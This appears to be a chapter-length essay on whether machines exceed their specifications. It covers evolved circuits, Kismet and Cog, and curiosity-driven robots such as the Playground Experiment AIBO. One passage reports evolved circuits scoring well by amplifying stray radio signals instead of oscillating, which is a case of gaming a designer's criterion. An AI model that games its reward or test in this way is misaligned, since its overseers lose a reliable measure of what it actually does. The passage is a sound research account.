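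Bird and Layzell's radio did involve a new kind of input. Paul Layzell wanted to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, without the capacitors engineers normally use for timing. He used a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors through many switches. Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so he rewarded any strong output signal, even noise, as well as the right frequency.

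Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. Bird and Layzell concluded that these were probably amplifying nearby computers' radio signals, which were steady enough to score well during each two-millisecond test. Tracks on the printed circuit board served as an aerial. Other circuits had different hidden dependencies, and some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

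Bird, Layzell and colleagues described the radio again in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* in 2003. An editing error made it sound as though the researchers had set up the aerial, and the journal published a correction saying that the circuits had done it. The correction matters because an aerial the researchers had built on purpose would have been part of the specification. Layzell had supplied the tracks and the scoring rule, but no one had meant the tracks to receive radio waves.

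### New words and new letters

Peter Cariani, whose classification of adaptive machines Bird and colleagues use, distinguishes recombining a device's existing elements from acquiring new ones. A standard Khepera, a small research robot, has eight infrared sensors, eight light sensors and two wheels. Each sensor gives one of 1,024 values, and each wheel motor accepts one of 81 settings. Bird and colleagues compare these values to the letters of an alphabet. A learning program can form new words by connecting readings to movements in ways nobody planned, but it can't add new letters. Similarly, Samuel's draughts program could reweight the terms on his list but could not invent new ones.

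The reason why an ordinary program in a fixed body can't add a letter is easy to state formally. Let *s*(*w*) be everything the sensors register when the world is in state *w*, and let *f* be the program, which turns readings into actions. Then for any two states:

$$s(w_1) = s(w_2) \;\Rightarrow\; f(s(w_1)) = f(s(w_2))$$

If a ringing bell and a silent one produce the same readings in a robot that has only light sensors, no program can make it respond differently to them. Rewriting *f* doesn't help, and neither does storing past readings if those were also the same. The robot needs a different *s*, so something physical about it has to change. Cariani therefore thought that computation alone could recombine a machine's basic elements but not add to them. Pask's dish did change physically, and Bird and Layzell point out that anyone modelling it would have had to add new variables as it grew.

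A robot can partly get around this limit by acting to change its sensor readings. Even with a fixed body, it can learn a lot that its sensors don't register directly. For example, a robot with a camera but no way of weighing things can learn something about a box's weight by pushing it and seeing how far it slides. Cariani (1998) includes such poking and pushing among the ways to extend what a device can sense, along with adding an instrument in front of an existing sensor, growing a new sensor, and building an internal analogue of the world.

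A deeper objection is that whether an element is new depends on how one describes the system. A physicist who listed every atom in Pask's dish could call the "ear" a rearrangement of atoms that were already there, and could say the same of a simulated dish with enough detail. Bird and Layzell reply that, in practice, whoever writes a simulation has to state how each stimulus affects each sensor and leave out whatever seems irrelevant, or the simulation would never finish. So the simulated robot can only use influences that someone thought to include. Bird and colleagues acknowledge that it is still controversial whether pure computation could generate new elements in principle.

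For robots and their designers, the practical answer is enough, because a specification describes sensors and circuits rather than atoms. If a device comes to respond to radio waves and its specification includes no receiver, it has gone beyond that specification, whatever a list of its atoms would show.

However, Pask's dish and Layzell's board could not move, so they were not robots. Bird and colleagues wrote in 2003 that no robot had yet built its own sensors. Little had changed by 2024, when *Metasensor* observed that work on evolving robot sensors often amounts to choosing a combination from the designer's library.

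### Homeokinesis

Pask, Thompson and Layzell all rewarded a particular result, but in *The Playful Machine* (2012), Ralf Der and Georg Martius describe robots that move in varied ways without any reward for a task. They call the principle homeokinesis, by analogy with homeostasis, which keeps a body's temperature or blood sugar steady. A homeokinetic robot maintains a certain kind of activity instead.

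The robot has a controller, which turns sensor readings into motor commands, and a model that predicts the next readings. If it only tried to reduce its prediction errors, it could succeed by sitting still. Der and Martius therefore gave it a different quantity to minimise, the time-loop error. After each step, the robot works out how much its earlier reading would have had to differ to account for the error in its prediction. For a robot with one sensor, this is:

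$$E = \left(\frac{\xi}{L}\right)^2$$

Here ξ is the prediction error, and *L* measures how strongly a small change in the present reading affects the next one, through the controller and the body. If ξ is 0.1, raising *L* from 0.5 to 2 reduces *E* from 0.04 to 0.0025. The controller can therefore reduce *E* by making the robot more sensitive to what it senses, which amplifies small disturbances into movement. If the movement becomes too wild, the model predicts it badly and ξ rises. Reducing *E* therefore pushes the robot away from both stillness and chaos.

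The resulting movements depend on the body. Der and Martius's simulated spherical robot, which moves by shifting weights inside its shell, began to roll and later changed the axis it rolled around. Its controller contained no instruction to roll, and the same rule produces other movements in a body with legs or joints. The robot kept adjusting its controller, so its movements came and went. It had not set rolling as a goal, and nothing made it practise until it could roll on demand.

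### The criterion stays with the designer

In these cases, a machine's body and surroundings clearly took its behaviour beyond its specification. Pask's dish and Thompson's chip also went beyond their specifications in knowledge and skill, because they acquired abilities that their makers had not known how to design. A new means of sensing matters for knowledge and skill because it widens what a machine could learn. But none of the devices represented a goal, and people had chosen the tests they had to pass.

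Layzell wanted an oscillator and got a radio instead, but the circuits scored well by the formula he had written, and that formula decided which ones survived. A gap between what a designer wants and what the designer's criterion rewards can produce very surprising results without giving the machine a criterion of its own.

Rafiee and Sutton distinguish between whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the criteria for success come from the agent or from outside. Pask's dish did not evaluate itself or supply the criteria, because Pask judged its output and decided what to reward. A homeokinetic robot evaluates itself by calculating *E* at every step without anyone watching, but Der and Martius chose *E* as the criterion.

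Walter's tortoise is a harder case because its ranking of lights changed without anyone rewiring it. When its battery ran low, it approached lights it had previously avoided. This change came from a flaw in the circuit, not from a rule Walter had intended to write. But the battery and amplifier were part of the body he had built, and the tortoise could not reject the ranking they produced. Some philosophers think this would be different for a body that had to maintain itself to go on existing, but Walter's tortoises stayed intact when their batteries ran out, and someone could recharge them.

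## What did the social robots Kismet and Cog learn?

After making insect-like robots, Rodney Brooks wanted to build a humanoid. In the early 1990s his group at MIT began work on Cog, which had a head, arms and a torso but no legs. They hoped it would become intelligent by acting on the world and dealing with people. Cynthia Breazeal, one of his graduate students, helped to build Cog's vision system. In 1997 she took a spare Cog head, gave it a longer neck, ears, eyebrows, lips and large blue eyes, and named the new robot Kismet. In Discover's *The Robot That Loves People* she explains that nobody was going to treat Cog like an infant, because it was built like a linebacker and had no facial expressions.

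Both robots were based on the hypothesis that a robot could learn as infants do if people treated it as they treat infants. In her doctoral thesis, *Sociable Machines*, Breazeal (2000) explains that learning is hard for a robot because it has to work out which of the many things it senses matter, which action to try, and whether the action worked. A person can help with all three by shaking a toy so that it stands out from the background, demonstrating a movement for the robot to copy, and smiling or frowning afterwards to show how well the robot did.

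Adults slow down, exaggerate and repeat themselves with babies without thinking about it, and they watch the baby's face for boredom or distress. Breazeal expected them to do the same for a robot that looked and reacted like a baby. She gave Kismet drives and facial expressions so that people would want to teach it and would do so at a pace it could manage.

### Drives, behaviours and a face

In 1998 Breazeal, in *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions*, described Kismet's motivation system as a network of simple units. Each unit computes an activation level *A*, which is a weighted sum like the one in Samuel's draughts program:

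$$A = w_1 i_1 + w_2 i_2 + \cdots + w_n i_n + b$$

The *i*'s are the unit's inputs, the *w*'s are their weights, and *b* is a constant called the bias. When *A* passes a threshold, the unit becomes active and sends some of its activation to connected units. Drives, behaviours, emotions, perceptions and movements are units of this kind. People tuned Kismet's weights by hand, unlike Samuel's program, which adjusted its own.

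A drive grows with time until something satisfies it. In the thesis, each drive runs from −2,000 to 2,000. High positive values mean the robot is under-stimulated, high negative values mean it is over-stimulated, and the range in between is balanced. The social drive concerns people, and Breazeal calls its two extremes "lonely" and "asocial". The stimulation drive works the same way for toys and other objects. A third drive, fatigue, builds up until the robot "sleeps", which returns all the drives to balance.

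A drive passes activation to a matching behaviour, and only that behaviour can reduce the drive. The behaviour for the social drive is playing with people, so a lonely robot with nobody in view searches for a face. If a person then stimulates the robot strongly, this input alone can keep the play behaviour going after the drive stops activating it. The drive then falls below its balanced range, and the robot starts trying to end the interaction.

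Drives also pass activation to the emotion units, each of which has a facial expression. A balanced drive favours happiness or interest, while an unbalanced one favours sadness, anger or fear. By 2000 Breazeal had added a stage between the drives and the emotion units that tags each influence on the robot with how arousing it is, how good or bad it is, and whether to approach or retreat. The emotion units then compete, and the winner determines the facial expression. Changing the expression takes less activation than changing what the robot does, so Kismet looks frightened before it turns away, which gives the person a chance to stop.

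Words like "lonely" and "emotion" are labels for numbers in this network. Breazeal wrote in the thesis that Kismet is not conscious and has no feelings.

### A lonely robot finds a face

An example shows how the parts work together. All its weights and values are invented, and it leaves out the tagging stage.

Suppose a "no face" signal is 1,000 when nobody is in view and 0 otherwise. The search unit adds half of this signal to half the social drive, then subtracts 300. The play unit adds 0.8 times a "face" signal to half the drive, then also subtracts 300. Sorrow is 0.6 times the drive, and annoyance is −0.6 times the drive. Results below zero count as zero, and every unit has a threshold of 500. While a face is in view, the drive falls by 100 a second until it is in balance. It falls further only if the face is too close.

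| Moment | Social drive | Face signal | Search | Play | Sorrow | Annoyance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in view | 1,200 | 0 | 800 | 300 | 720 | 0 |
| A face appears | 1,200 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,100 | 720 | 0 |
| 10 seconds later | 200 | 1,000 | 0 | 600 | 120 | 0 |
| After 12 seconds of crowding | −1,000 | 1,800 | 0 | 640 | 0 | 600 |
| 4 seconds after that | −1,400 | 1,800 | 0 | 440 | 0 | 840 |

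At first the robot frowns and looks around. It can't play, because the drive alone leaves the play unit below its threshold. When a face appears, play takes over from search, the drive falls and the frown fades. Then the person leans in too close. The drive is now negative and no longer supports play, but the face signal is strong enough to keep play going, and the robot looks annoyed. If the robot pulls away only when annoyance passes 800, it does so in the last row, a few seconds after its face first showed a problem. Once the person is out of view, the drive slowly climbs again.

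The recorded runs follow much the same course. Breazeal reports that in one, Kismet began with a sad face because nothing had stimulated it for some time. An experimenter waved a toy gently, and the face changed to interest. After about 45 seconds the experimenter began waving the toy in large sweeps, and Kismet looked increasingly fearful until the experimenter stopped, just before the robot would have turned away. These runs are better evidence than the tests in the 1998 paper, in which a person set the robot's inputs with on-screen sliders.

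### What Kismet had learned by 2000

None of this required Kismet to learn anything. In 1998 Breazeal left what the robot would learn, and how, to later papers, and the version she tested lacked the parts connected with learning. Two years later, the thesis still described the learning itself as future work. People had hand-crafted the detectors that triggered each emotion and had specified how good, bad or arousing each trigger was.

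The 1998 design also had a fourth drive, called security. The robot was supposed to learn to predict the effects of its actions, and this drive would keep it in situations where most of its predictions were correct but some failed. The drive could not have worked without learned predictions, and by 2000 it was no longer on the list of drives. The thesis mentions a "mastery/curiosity drive" only as a possible extension. So Kismet had programmed social behaviour but no programmed curiosity, in the sense of a reward for novelty or learning.

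Kismet did have one trained part, a program that judged from a speaker's tone of voice whether she was praising the robot, scolding it, comforting it, trying to get its attention or just talking. The researchers recorded 726 utterances by two women who often looked after Kismet, and fitted a statistical model to the pitch and loudness of the recordings. The program correctly classified 82 per cent of 371 new utterances by the same women.

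The program learned the exact boundary between praise and comfort in training; nobody had typed it in. But the training ended before Kismet used the program, so the trained program was part of the specification, like the cameras. The designers also built in the effect of each tone. A scolding lowered Kismet's mood because they had tagged scolding as bad, not because anything bad had ever followed one.

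Breazeal described how Kismet might learn. Suppose Kismet babbles a sound, a person happens to bring a toy, and the toy satisfies the robot's stimulation drive. If the robot treated that satisfaction as a reward, it could learn to make the sound when the drive was high. The person might start to hear the sound as a request, and after enough games the robot would have a simple word. Praise could serve as a second signal. A robot praised for touching one object and scolded for touching another could learn to treat them differently, even if its designers had never heard of either.

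If this had worked, Kismet would have gone beyond its specification in knowledge and skill. It might also have gained a new goal, if it had come to represent the arrival of a toy as something to bring about. Its standards would have stayed the same. Toys would still have had value because they brought a built-in drive into balance, and praise because Kismet's designers had marked it as good.

Press accounts from the time disagree about whether Kismet learned. *Discover* (1998) reported that it "isn't really learning yet". In *Discover*'s longer profile, Breazeal was still working on the learning algorithms and planned to add the emotion of surprise when she installed them. But *Time*'s "The Machine Nurturer" reported that Breazeal's approach "allows Kismet to learn much like a human baby would". The same article lists things she hoped Kismet would eventually do, such as asking for a toy by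 name and remembering the people it met. *Time* seems to have mistaken the purpose of the design for its result. Breazeal's thesis, submitted in May 2000, supports *Discover*'s account.

In 2002 Lijin Aryananda, who had helped with Kismet's hearing and vision, reported a first attempt at getting the robot to learn people's faces without anyone labelling them. This was a real addition, but Kismet was still far from learning what its own expressions mean to other people.

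### What Cog learned

Cog's record is better, at least for physical skills. According to the profile in Discover, it threw and caught a ball, played with a Slinky and drummed along to rock music. But these examples don't show which skills Cog learned and which people programmed, so the experiments in which it started without a skill are more useful.

*Self-Taught Visually-Guided Pointing for a Humanoid Robot* (Marjanović, Scassellati and Williamson, 1996) describes how Cog learned to point at things it saw. Cog first learned how far to move its eyes to centre something it had seen off to one side, then used this skill to train its arm. It looked at a target, reached towards it, found its hand in the camera image by detecting the hand's movement, and measured how far the hand was from the target. The eye-movement skill let Cog convert that distance into a correction for the next reach, so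 nobody had to tell it where its hand should have gone.

*Early Integration of Vision and Manipulation* (Metta and Fitzpatrick, 2003) describes a later experiment in which Cog poked objects with its arm. When an object suddenly moved, the robot could tell it apart from the table behind it. By poking several objects repeatedly, Cog learned that a toy car tends to roll in the direction it points, while a bottle tends to roll at right angles to its length. It could then choose a poke that would make the object roll.

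Both experiments pass the test for knowledge and skill. Cog learned by acting how its gaze relates to its arm and how a bottle rolls, neither of which the engineers had programmed. But the engineers had decided that it should point and poke and had written the measures of success, and Cog did not adopt rolling bottles as a goal of its own.

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who worked with the Cog team, had much higher hopes. In *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot* (1994), he expected Cog to have a long artificial infancy, learning from experience instead of starting with an adult's knowledge. The researchers could monitor everything that happened inside it. Dennett argued that if Cog ever held robust conversations in something like a natural language, it would rival the monitors and the theorists reading them as a source of knowledge about what it was doing and feeling,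 and why.

That would have been a remarkable step beyond a specification, because people would have had reason to ask the robot about its aims instead of looking them up in its design. But Dennett's claim depended on Cog learning to converse, and it learned only some simpler skills. Development had stopped by 2003, and Cog went to the MIT Museum. Cog therefore provides no evidence for Dennett's claim, though it doesn't refute it either.

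### How people read the robots

The idea for Kismet came from an interaction in which Cog appeared to take turns with Breazeal. She wiggled an eraser in front of Cog, which looked at it and reached for it. When she wiggled it again, Cog reached again. Brooks was surprised when he watched the tape, because nobody had programmed Cog to take turns. He told Discover that Breazeal had been doing the turn-taking herself without realising it.

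Breazeal gives a more deflating account in her thesis. One program moved Cog's eyes and head towards anything that moved, while another repeated the same reach and grasp. The programs did not communicate, and the arm had no information from the cameras, so it missed the eraser. To an onlooker, though, Cog seemed to be trying to pick the eraser up while Breazeal helped. She concluded that getting a robot to play with people in a human-like way would be easier than she had thought.

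Breazeal deliberately used this tendency in designing Kismet. One of her aims was to promote "the illusion of a socially aware robotic creature", and she tested whether people could read its signals. In one test, seventeen people, most of them twelve-year-olds, chose from ten labels for photographs of its face. Their accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for fear to 83 per cent for sorrow, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Seven people who watched videos instead did somewhat better on most expressions. The samples were small, and choosing from a list is easier than describing a face freely, but people could clearly read Kismet's expressions well above chance.

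In another study, five women, each speaking a different language, praised, scolded, comforted and called to Kismet. One was a regular caregiver and the other four were new to the robot. The speech program recognised 20 of the new speakers' 23 strongest scoldings but only 8 of their 20 strongest calls for attention. The women repeated themselves, with more exaggeration, until Kismet's face changed in the way they wanted. Several felt guilty after a successful scolding, and looked round at the experimenter in distress when the robot hung its head.

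The most informative study on learning had only three participants, who were simply asked to talk to Kismet. The robot answered in babble, leaning forward to signal that it had finished and back to signal that it was about to "speak". At first the participants talked for too long, and they and the robot kept interrupting each other. Then the participants began to use shorter phrases and wait for the robot's signals. For one participant, successive stretches of smooth exchange lasted 7, 21 and 44 seconds, and a fourth had reached 37 seconds when the session ended. Across all three participants, about 82 per cent of turns went smoothly.

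The conversations with Kismet improved because the people were learning. Kismet's turn-taking rules were the same at the end of each session as at the start, but an observer who watched only the exchange could easily have credited the robot with some of the improvement.

In the summer of 2001, Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, worked with Breazeal, Scassellati and others to introduce Kismet and Cog to sixty children aged five to thirteen. They describe the children's responses in *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*. Many children tried to make the robots like them. When a robot failed to respond, they often decided that it was ill, tired, deaf or shy, so even a breakdown could make it seem more like a creature with moods. Scassellati also showed children how Cog worked, and let them see through its cameras and control its movements. Many still treated it as a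 companion afterwards.

These studies had no comparison robot, so we can't tell from them which features of the machines caused the impression. Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2022) ran a better controlled experiment in *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*. Their robot was a small rolling ball with no expressive face. One version kept adapting its controller to make its sensor readings varied but predictable, much like the homeokinetic robots of Der and Martius. The other reacted to its sensors but did not adapt. Twenty-four people interacted with both versions and filled in questionnaires after each.

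Participants rated the intrinsically motivated version significantly higher for warmth, meaning how friendly and trustworthy it seemed. Both versions had the same body, so the difference must have come from how the robot moved. This suggests that intrinsic motivation can affect how people see a robot even without big eyes and a smile. But the study was small and used one very simple machine, and a robot can seem warm without having chosen anything.

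Evidence that a robot is choosing has to be something we would be less likely to see if it were not. An impression of will is weak evidence because people readily form one even when the robot isn't choosing. Cog seemed to want the eraser when its arm was only repeating a movement. A simple test would have been to move the eraser to the other side of the table. Cog's eyes would have followed it, but its arm would have kept reaching for the same place.

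### Infants get credit in advance too

Breazeal would reply that people treat babies the same way. In the 1998 paper she cites experiments by the psychologist Kenneth Kaye, who argued that the mother of a very young infant supplies all the meaning in their exchanges. The baby doesn't know what its smiles and cries mean to her, but she treats them as answers, leaves pauses for the baby to fill, and counts whatever it does next as its turn.

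Breazeal's thesis describes how infants, at around four months, begin to break eye contact and look elsewhere, apparently at nothing in particular. If the baby moves an arm towards an object, the mother assumes that it wants the object and hands it over. Because she does this consistently, the baby can learn how its movements affect other people, and eventually it reaches in order to be given things. In Breazeal's account, adults have to treat infants as if they already had intentions, because this is part of how infants develop them.

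People who talk to Kismet as if it understood may therefore be doing exactly what a learner needs, rather than just being foolish. And if a robot's meanings couldn't be its own because people supplied them first, the same would be true of every child's.

But a mother who treats her baby's babble as conversation is at first wrong about what the baby means. She becomes right later because the baby learns from her responses. Kismet's caregivers also treated its babble as meaningful, but as of 2000 the robot had no way to learn from their responses. Even if they answered a particular babble with the same toy a hundred times, Kismet would not learn to use that babble to request the toy.

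The comparison with infants therefore supports Breazeal's hypothesis about how a robot might learn, but it doesn't show that Kismet had intentions. To find out whether a later robot had them, researchers could bring in a stranger who doesn't know its games and ignores its first attempt to ask for a toy. A child who wants the toy will point, fetch an adult or make more noise. If the robot also tried other ways of getting the toy, and stopped once it had it, the meaning of its behaviour would no longer depend on someone interpreting it generously.

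## How does programmed curiosity work, and what have curious robots learned?

Kismet relied on people to bring it things to learn about, but had no way of learning about them. The designers of a curious robot want it to find such things by itself. They can't list these things in advance, so they need a number the robot can compute from its own predictions and sensor readings, and that is high wherever there is something to learn.

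### Rewarding the fall in error

The obvious way to program curiosity is to reward a robot for its prediction errors. A robot predicts badly where it has learned little, so this reward should send it there. As its predictions improve, the reward shrinks and the robot moves on. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a system of this kind around 1990 and called the two effects curiosity and boredom.

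Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, explained the problem with rewarding a system for prediction error when part of the world is random. Practice can't make random events predictable, so the error and the reward stay high, and the system keeps returning to those events. The same thing can happen with events that follow rules the learner can't work out. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example of a robot that runs fast into a wall. Each bounce depends on details of the wall and the robot's body that it can't sense, so a robot rewarded for error might keep ramming the wall.

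Rewarding accurate predictions would be no better. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) compares an agent that always stays in the dark with one that sits in front of a screen of white noise. Neither has anything to learn, because the darkness is already completely predictable and the noise can't be predicted at all.

Schmidhuber's solution was to reward improvement. He added a second module that estimates how wrong the predictor is likely to be in a given situation, and updated this estimate after each observation. When the module estimates expected error, the reward is:

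$$r = c_{\text{before}} - c_{\text{after}}$$

Here *c* is the expected error in the situation, and the reward is how much it falls after the update. If it falls from 0.30 to 0.27, the reward is 0.03. In front of white noise, the estimate soon fluctuates around a high value, so the rewards and penalties roughly cancel out.

He tested the idea in an artificial world with 100 states, some of which reacted predictably and some at random. The curious system soon concentrated on the states where it could improve, so its errors on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than those of a system that explored at random. The test did not involve a robot, which would face a harder problem because its sensor readings vary continuously and it never meets exactly the same situation twice.

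### A separate record for each activity

A robot that measures its progress simply by comparing its latest errors with its earlier ones will also misjudge that progress whenever it changes activity. Suppose it spends a minute failing to predict radio static and then turns to a blank wall. Its errors drop sharply, so it gets a large reward even though it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that such a robot could get more reward by switching between activities than by improving at any of them.

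Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, therefore compares errors only within groups of similar situations, which they call regions. The robot starts with a single region and repeats these steps:

1. It considers a sample of the actions open to it and finds which region each one falls into, given what it is sensing.
2. It usually takes the action whose region has the highest learning progress. The rest of the time, typically 35 per cent, it acts at random.
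3. It predicts what its sensors will register after the action, acts, and compares the prediction with the result.
4. It adds the squared error to that region's list and stores the experience.
5. If the region now holds too many experiences, it splits the region in two.

The program splits a region along one sensor or motor value, looking for the cut that makes the results within each side as alike as possible. For example, a cut by direction of gaze might separate bites that close on a toy from bites that close on air. The designers wrote this splitting rule but not the categories it produces. Each region also has its own predictor. The one used in the experiments was very simple: it finds the most similar past experience and predicts the same result.

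The learning progress *L* in a region is its earlier mean error minus its recent mean error. With the paper's typical settings, it is:

$$L = \frac{1}{26}\sum_{i=15}^{40} e_i \;-\; \frac{1}{26}\sum_{i=0}^{25} e_i$$

Here *e*₀ is the latest squared error in the region, *e*₁ is the one before it, and so on. Each average covers 26 errors, and the earlier one ends fifteen steps back. Without averaging, a single lucky prediction can look like progress. Oudeyer and colleagues criticised Schmidhuber's version for this, because it compared the system just before and just after one experience.

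Suppose the hypothetical robot arm with the ball and the bell also has a radio on its table, tuned to static. The figures here are invented:

| Activity | Earlier mean error | Recent mean error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening to static | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| Watching the bare table | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Rolling the ball at the bell | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

An arm rewarded for error would listen to the static, and one rewarded for accuracy would watch the table. An arm rewarded for learning progress rolls the ball. If its random actions are spread evenly over the three activities, it spends about 77 per cent of its time on the ball. Once its error there has settled at, say, 0.05, its progress is zero and the ball earns no more reward than the table. A random action may then lead the arm to something it is still improving at, such as tapping the bell with its gripper.

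Oudeyer and colleagues simplified the algorithm to seek only the reward from the next action, which limits what a robot can learn with it. The arm would therefore not make a series of dull movements to fetch a new object from the far end of the table, however much it could then learn from the object.

The algorithm was tested in a simulation before it was used on a physical robot. A two-wheeled robot shared a room with a toy and had to predict how far away the toy would be after each action. The robot also made a sound, and its pitch controlled the toy. One range of pitches made the toy move at random, and another made it jump to the robot. A third made it stand still, so its distance depended on how the robot drove. The robot had no built-in distinction between controlling its sound and controlling its wheels.

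After about 250 random actions, the robot concentrated on the sounds that brought the toy to it, which were the easiest to learn about. Later it switched to the sounds that stopped the toy, and varied its wheel speeds. It mostly avoided the sounds that made the toy move at random.

The researchers tested how well the robot predicted the distance to a stationary toy. At first, a robot acting at random did better, because a third of its actions happened to be relevant while the curious robot was still exploring the easy sounds. The curious robot overtook it after about 3,000 actions. Over 100 repetitions, the curious robot reached its best performance 2.6 times faster on average and made slightly smaller errors. This is good evidence that the rule can find the learnable part of a small world that also contains noise, although the researchers had built that world with one part of each kind.

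### The Playground Experiment

The physical robot was an AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony. In the version that Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner reported in 2007, it lay on a baby's play mat with several toys, including one it could bite and one it could bash. It could not walk. Kaplan and Oudeyer ran a second version with an "adult" robot, and the two differed as follows:

| | Toys only | With the "adult" robot |
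|---|---|---|
| Actions | Turn the head (2 numbers), bash with a front leg (2), crouch and bite (1) | The same, plus the pitch and length of a sound (2) |
| Sensors | Three yes-or-no signals: an object in view, something in the mouth, something swinging in front of the head | The same, plus the pitch and length of any sound heard |
| Runs | Several on the robot, 200 in a computer model | Several on the robot |

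The researchers stuck black-and-white tags on the toys so the camera could detect them. The swinging sensor also responded to people walking past, and the researchers didn't try to prevent this noise. Each action took about a second, and every toy came to rest before the next action. This made the task much easier to learn, because the result of an action never depended on what the robot had done before.

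The robot started with no information about how its actions and sensors were related. It had to learn that a bite registered in the mouth only when its head pointed at the right toy. Bashing was harder because the robot had to swing its leg at the toy and also look at it, or the sensor wouldn't pick up the movement. Random actions rarely had any effect.

The paper describes one run in detail. After a period of random movement, the robot mostly just looked around. It then bit, and later bashed, in all directions without aiming at the toys. Next it stopped both and moved its head around near one of the objects, learning how the object went in and out of view. Then it concentrated on biting while facing the toy it could bite, and often succeeded. Finally, it spent a period bashing the right toy.

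A run on the real robot took several hours, and no two runs were alike. To get enough runs for statistics, the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions and their results, trained a program to predict the results, and let the curiosity algorithm act on this program instead of the real mat.

In all 200 of these runs, the robot went through a period of repeatedly biting the right toy, and in 78 per cent it went through one of repeatedly bashing the right toy. In 34 per cent it followed the full sequence the researchers had defined, in which looking came first and both biting and bashing were badly aimed before they were well aimed. Most runs fitted the sequence if looking didn't have to come first. In a large majority of runs, the robot focused on biting before bashing. The exceptions included one run in which it focused on bashing first and another in which well-aimed bashing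 appeared before any other focused activity.

Oudeyer and colleagues consider 34 per cent high, given how many orders were possible. The figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the same activities would fall into that order by chance. The 200 runs also shared one model of one mat, so they varied because of the algorithm's random choices and not because of differences in toys or robots. The results for biting and bashing are more convincing, since a robot acting at random would rarely do either successfully. They show that the robot gained a skill, although no one tested whether it could still bite on request after its interest had shifted to other activities.

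*The Playground Experiment*, the first report on the project, by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, emphasises that nobody constructed the sequence by hand. This is true, since no line of the program puts biting before bashing or tells the robot to bite at all. Designers usually train a robot on a series of exercises that they have arranged from easy to hard.

But the designers had a lot of indirect influence on the order, because they decided how many numbers would control each movement. Looking takes two numbers, biting takes three because the robot bites in the direction it is facing, and bashing takes four. The activities tended to appear in that order. If the designers had let the robot bash with one number and bite with five, bashing might well have come first.

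### Was the interest in the other robot social?

In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) tested whether a robot with no special drive to communicate would still take an interest in vocal exchange. They used the second version, in which another AIBO imitated the learner's sounds.

After the random phase, the learner used one part of its body at a time, often on the wrong object, for instance by trying to bite the adult robot or barking at the elephant ear on the mat. It then matched its actions to suitable objects, biting the ear and bashing a hanging toy. Finally, it concentrated on making sounds towards the adult and listening to the replies. Oudeyer and Kaplan explain that vocal exchange came last because pitch and length vary continuously, so they take longer to learn to predict than a yes-or-no signal from the mouth. They report a similar progression in most of their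 runs but give no statistics.

The researchers acknowledge that they designed the robot and its surroundings to make communication stand out for a learner of this kind. On the mat, a sound could only trigger a reply. They argue that the learner had no built-in knowledge of this. Its voice was two more unlabelled motor values, its camera could not distinguish the other robot from a toy, and the same rule had led it to bite and then to exchange sounds. They describe the result as a primitive form of vocal interaction, not as language.

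So the researchers set up the social situation, and the learner discovered that it could learn from it. A loudspeaker programmed to echo the learner would have worked just as well, so it would be a mistake to call this an interest in company. The learner should also lose interest once it can predict the replies, whereas Kismet's social drive builds up again after every game. A good control would be an adult robot that answers with random sounds. It would seem just as talkative to a person watching, but if the explanation is right, the learner should soon ignore it.

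### Empowerment

Learning progress is only one way to reward a robot without specifying a task. Another is empowerment, which rewards a robot for being in situations where its actions have a large influence on what it will sense next. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined it as a channel capacity, the greatest amount of information that can pass from the robot's actions to its later sensor readings:

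$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} \left[ H(S') - H(S' \mid A) \right]$$

*H*(*S*′) is the uncertainty about the next sensor reading *S*′, and *H*(*S*′ | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains after learning the robot's action *A*. The difference is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reading. The maximum is over *p*(*a*), all the possible ways to assign probabilities to the robot's actions. The result is in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

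Suppose the arm has four movements. If it is beside the ball and the bell, and each movement reliably leads to a different reading, its empowerment is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions can identify one of four possibilities. If the arm is jammed against a wall and all four movements give the same reading, its empowerment is zero. It is also zero if the arm can only listen to static, because the readings vary a great deal but don't depend on how the arm moves.

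An arm that seeks empowerment therefore avoids both the dark room and the noisy screen, as one that seeks learning progress does. The two arms behave differently once they have mastered the ball and the bell. The arm that seeks learning progress leaves because its progress there has fallen to zero, but the arm that seeks empowerment has reason to stay because it can still produce four different effects, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. A robot can calculate its empowerment only if it knows what its actions would do, and it usually has to learn this first. Some variants reward an increase in empowerment instead, which makes them more like learning progress.

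Empowerment also depends on which sensors the designer chose, because effects that the arm can't sense add nothing to it.

### Twenty algorithms and a fruit fly

Researchers have since proposed many more rules of this kind and have usually judged them by how well they prepare an agent for a later task. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, compared twenty of these rules with data from fruit flies. The data came from Brezovec and colleagues, who recorded the brain activity of nine flies as each walked on a ball in the dark with its head held still. Activity in one brain region weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds later.

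Kutscher and colleagues trained an agent with each rule in a detailed simulation of a fly's body. Every tenth of a second, each agent chose one of seven ready-made movements: forward, left, hard left, right, hard right, stop or groom. It practised in arenas with obstacles and smells, over 50 million choices, and its only reward was the intrinsic one. The researchers then stopped all learning and put each agent on a simulated ball in the dark for nine half-hour sessions, to match the nine flies.

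The closest match was DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". It extends the idea behind empowerment from single actions to whole ways of behaving. The training program gives the agent a randomly drawn number *z*, which stands for a "skill", and a second network tries to guess the number from what the agent senses. The reward at each step is:

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s, z)$$

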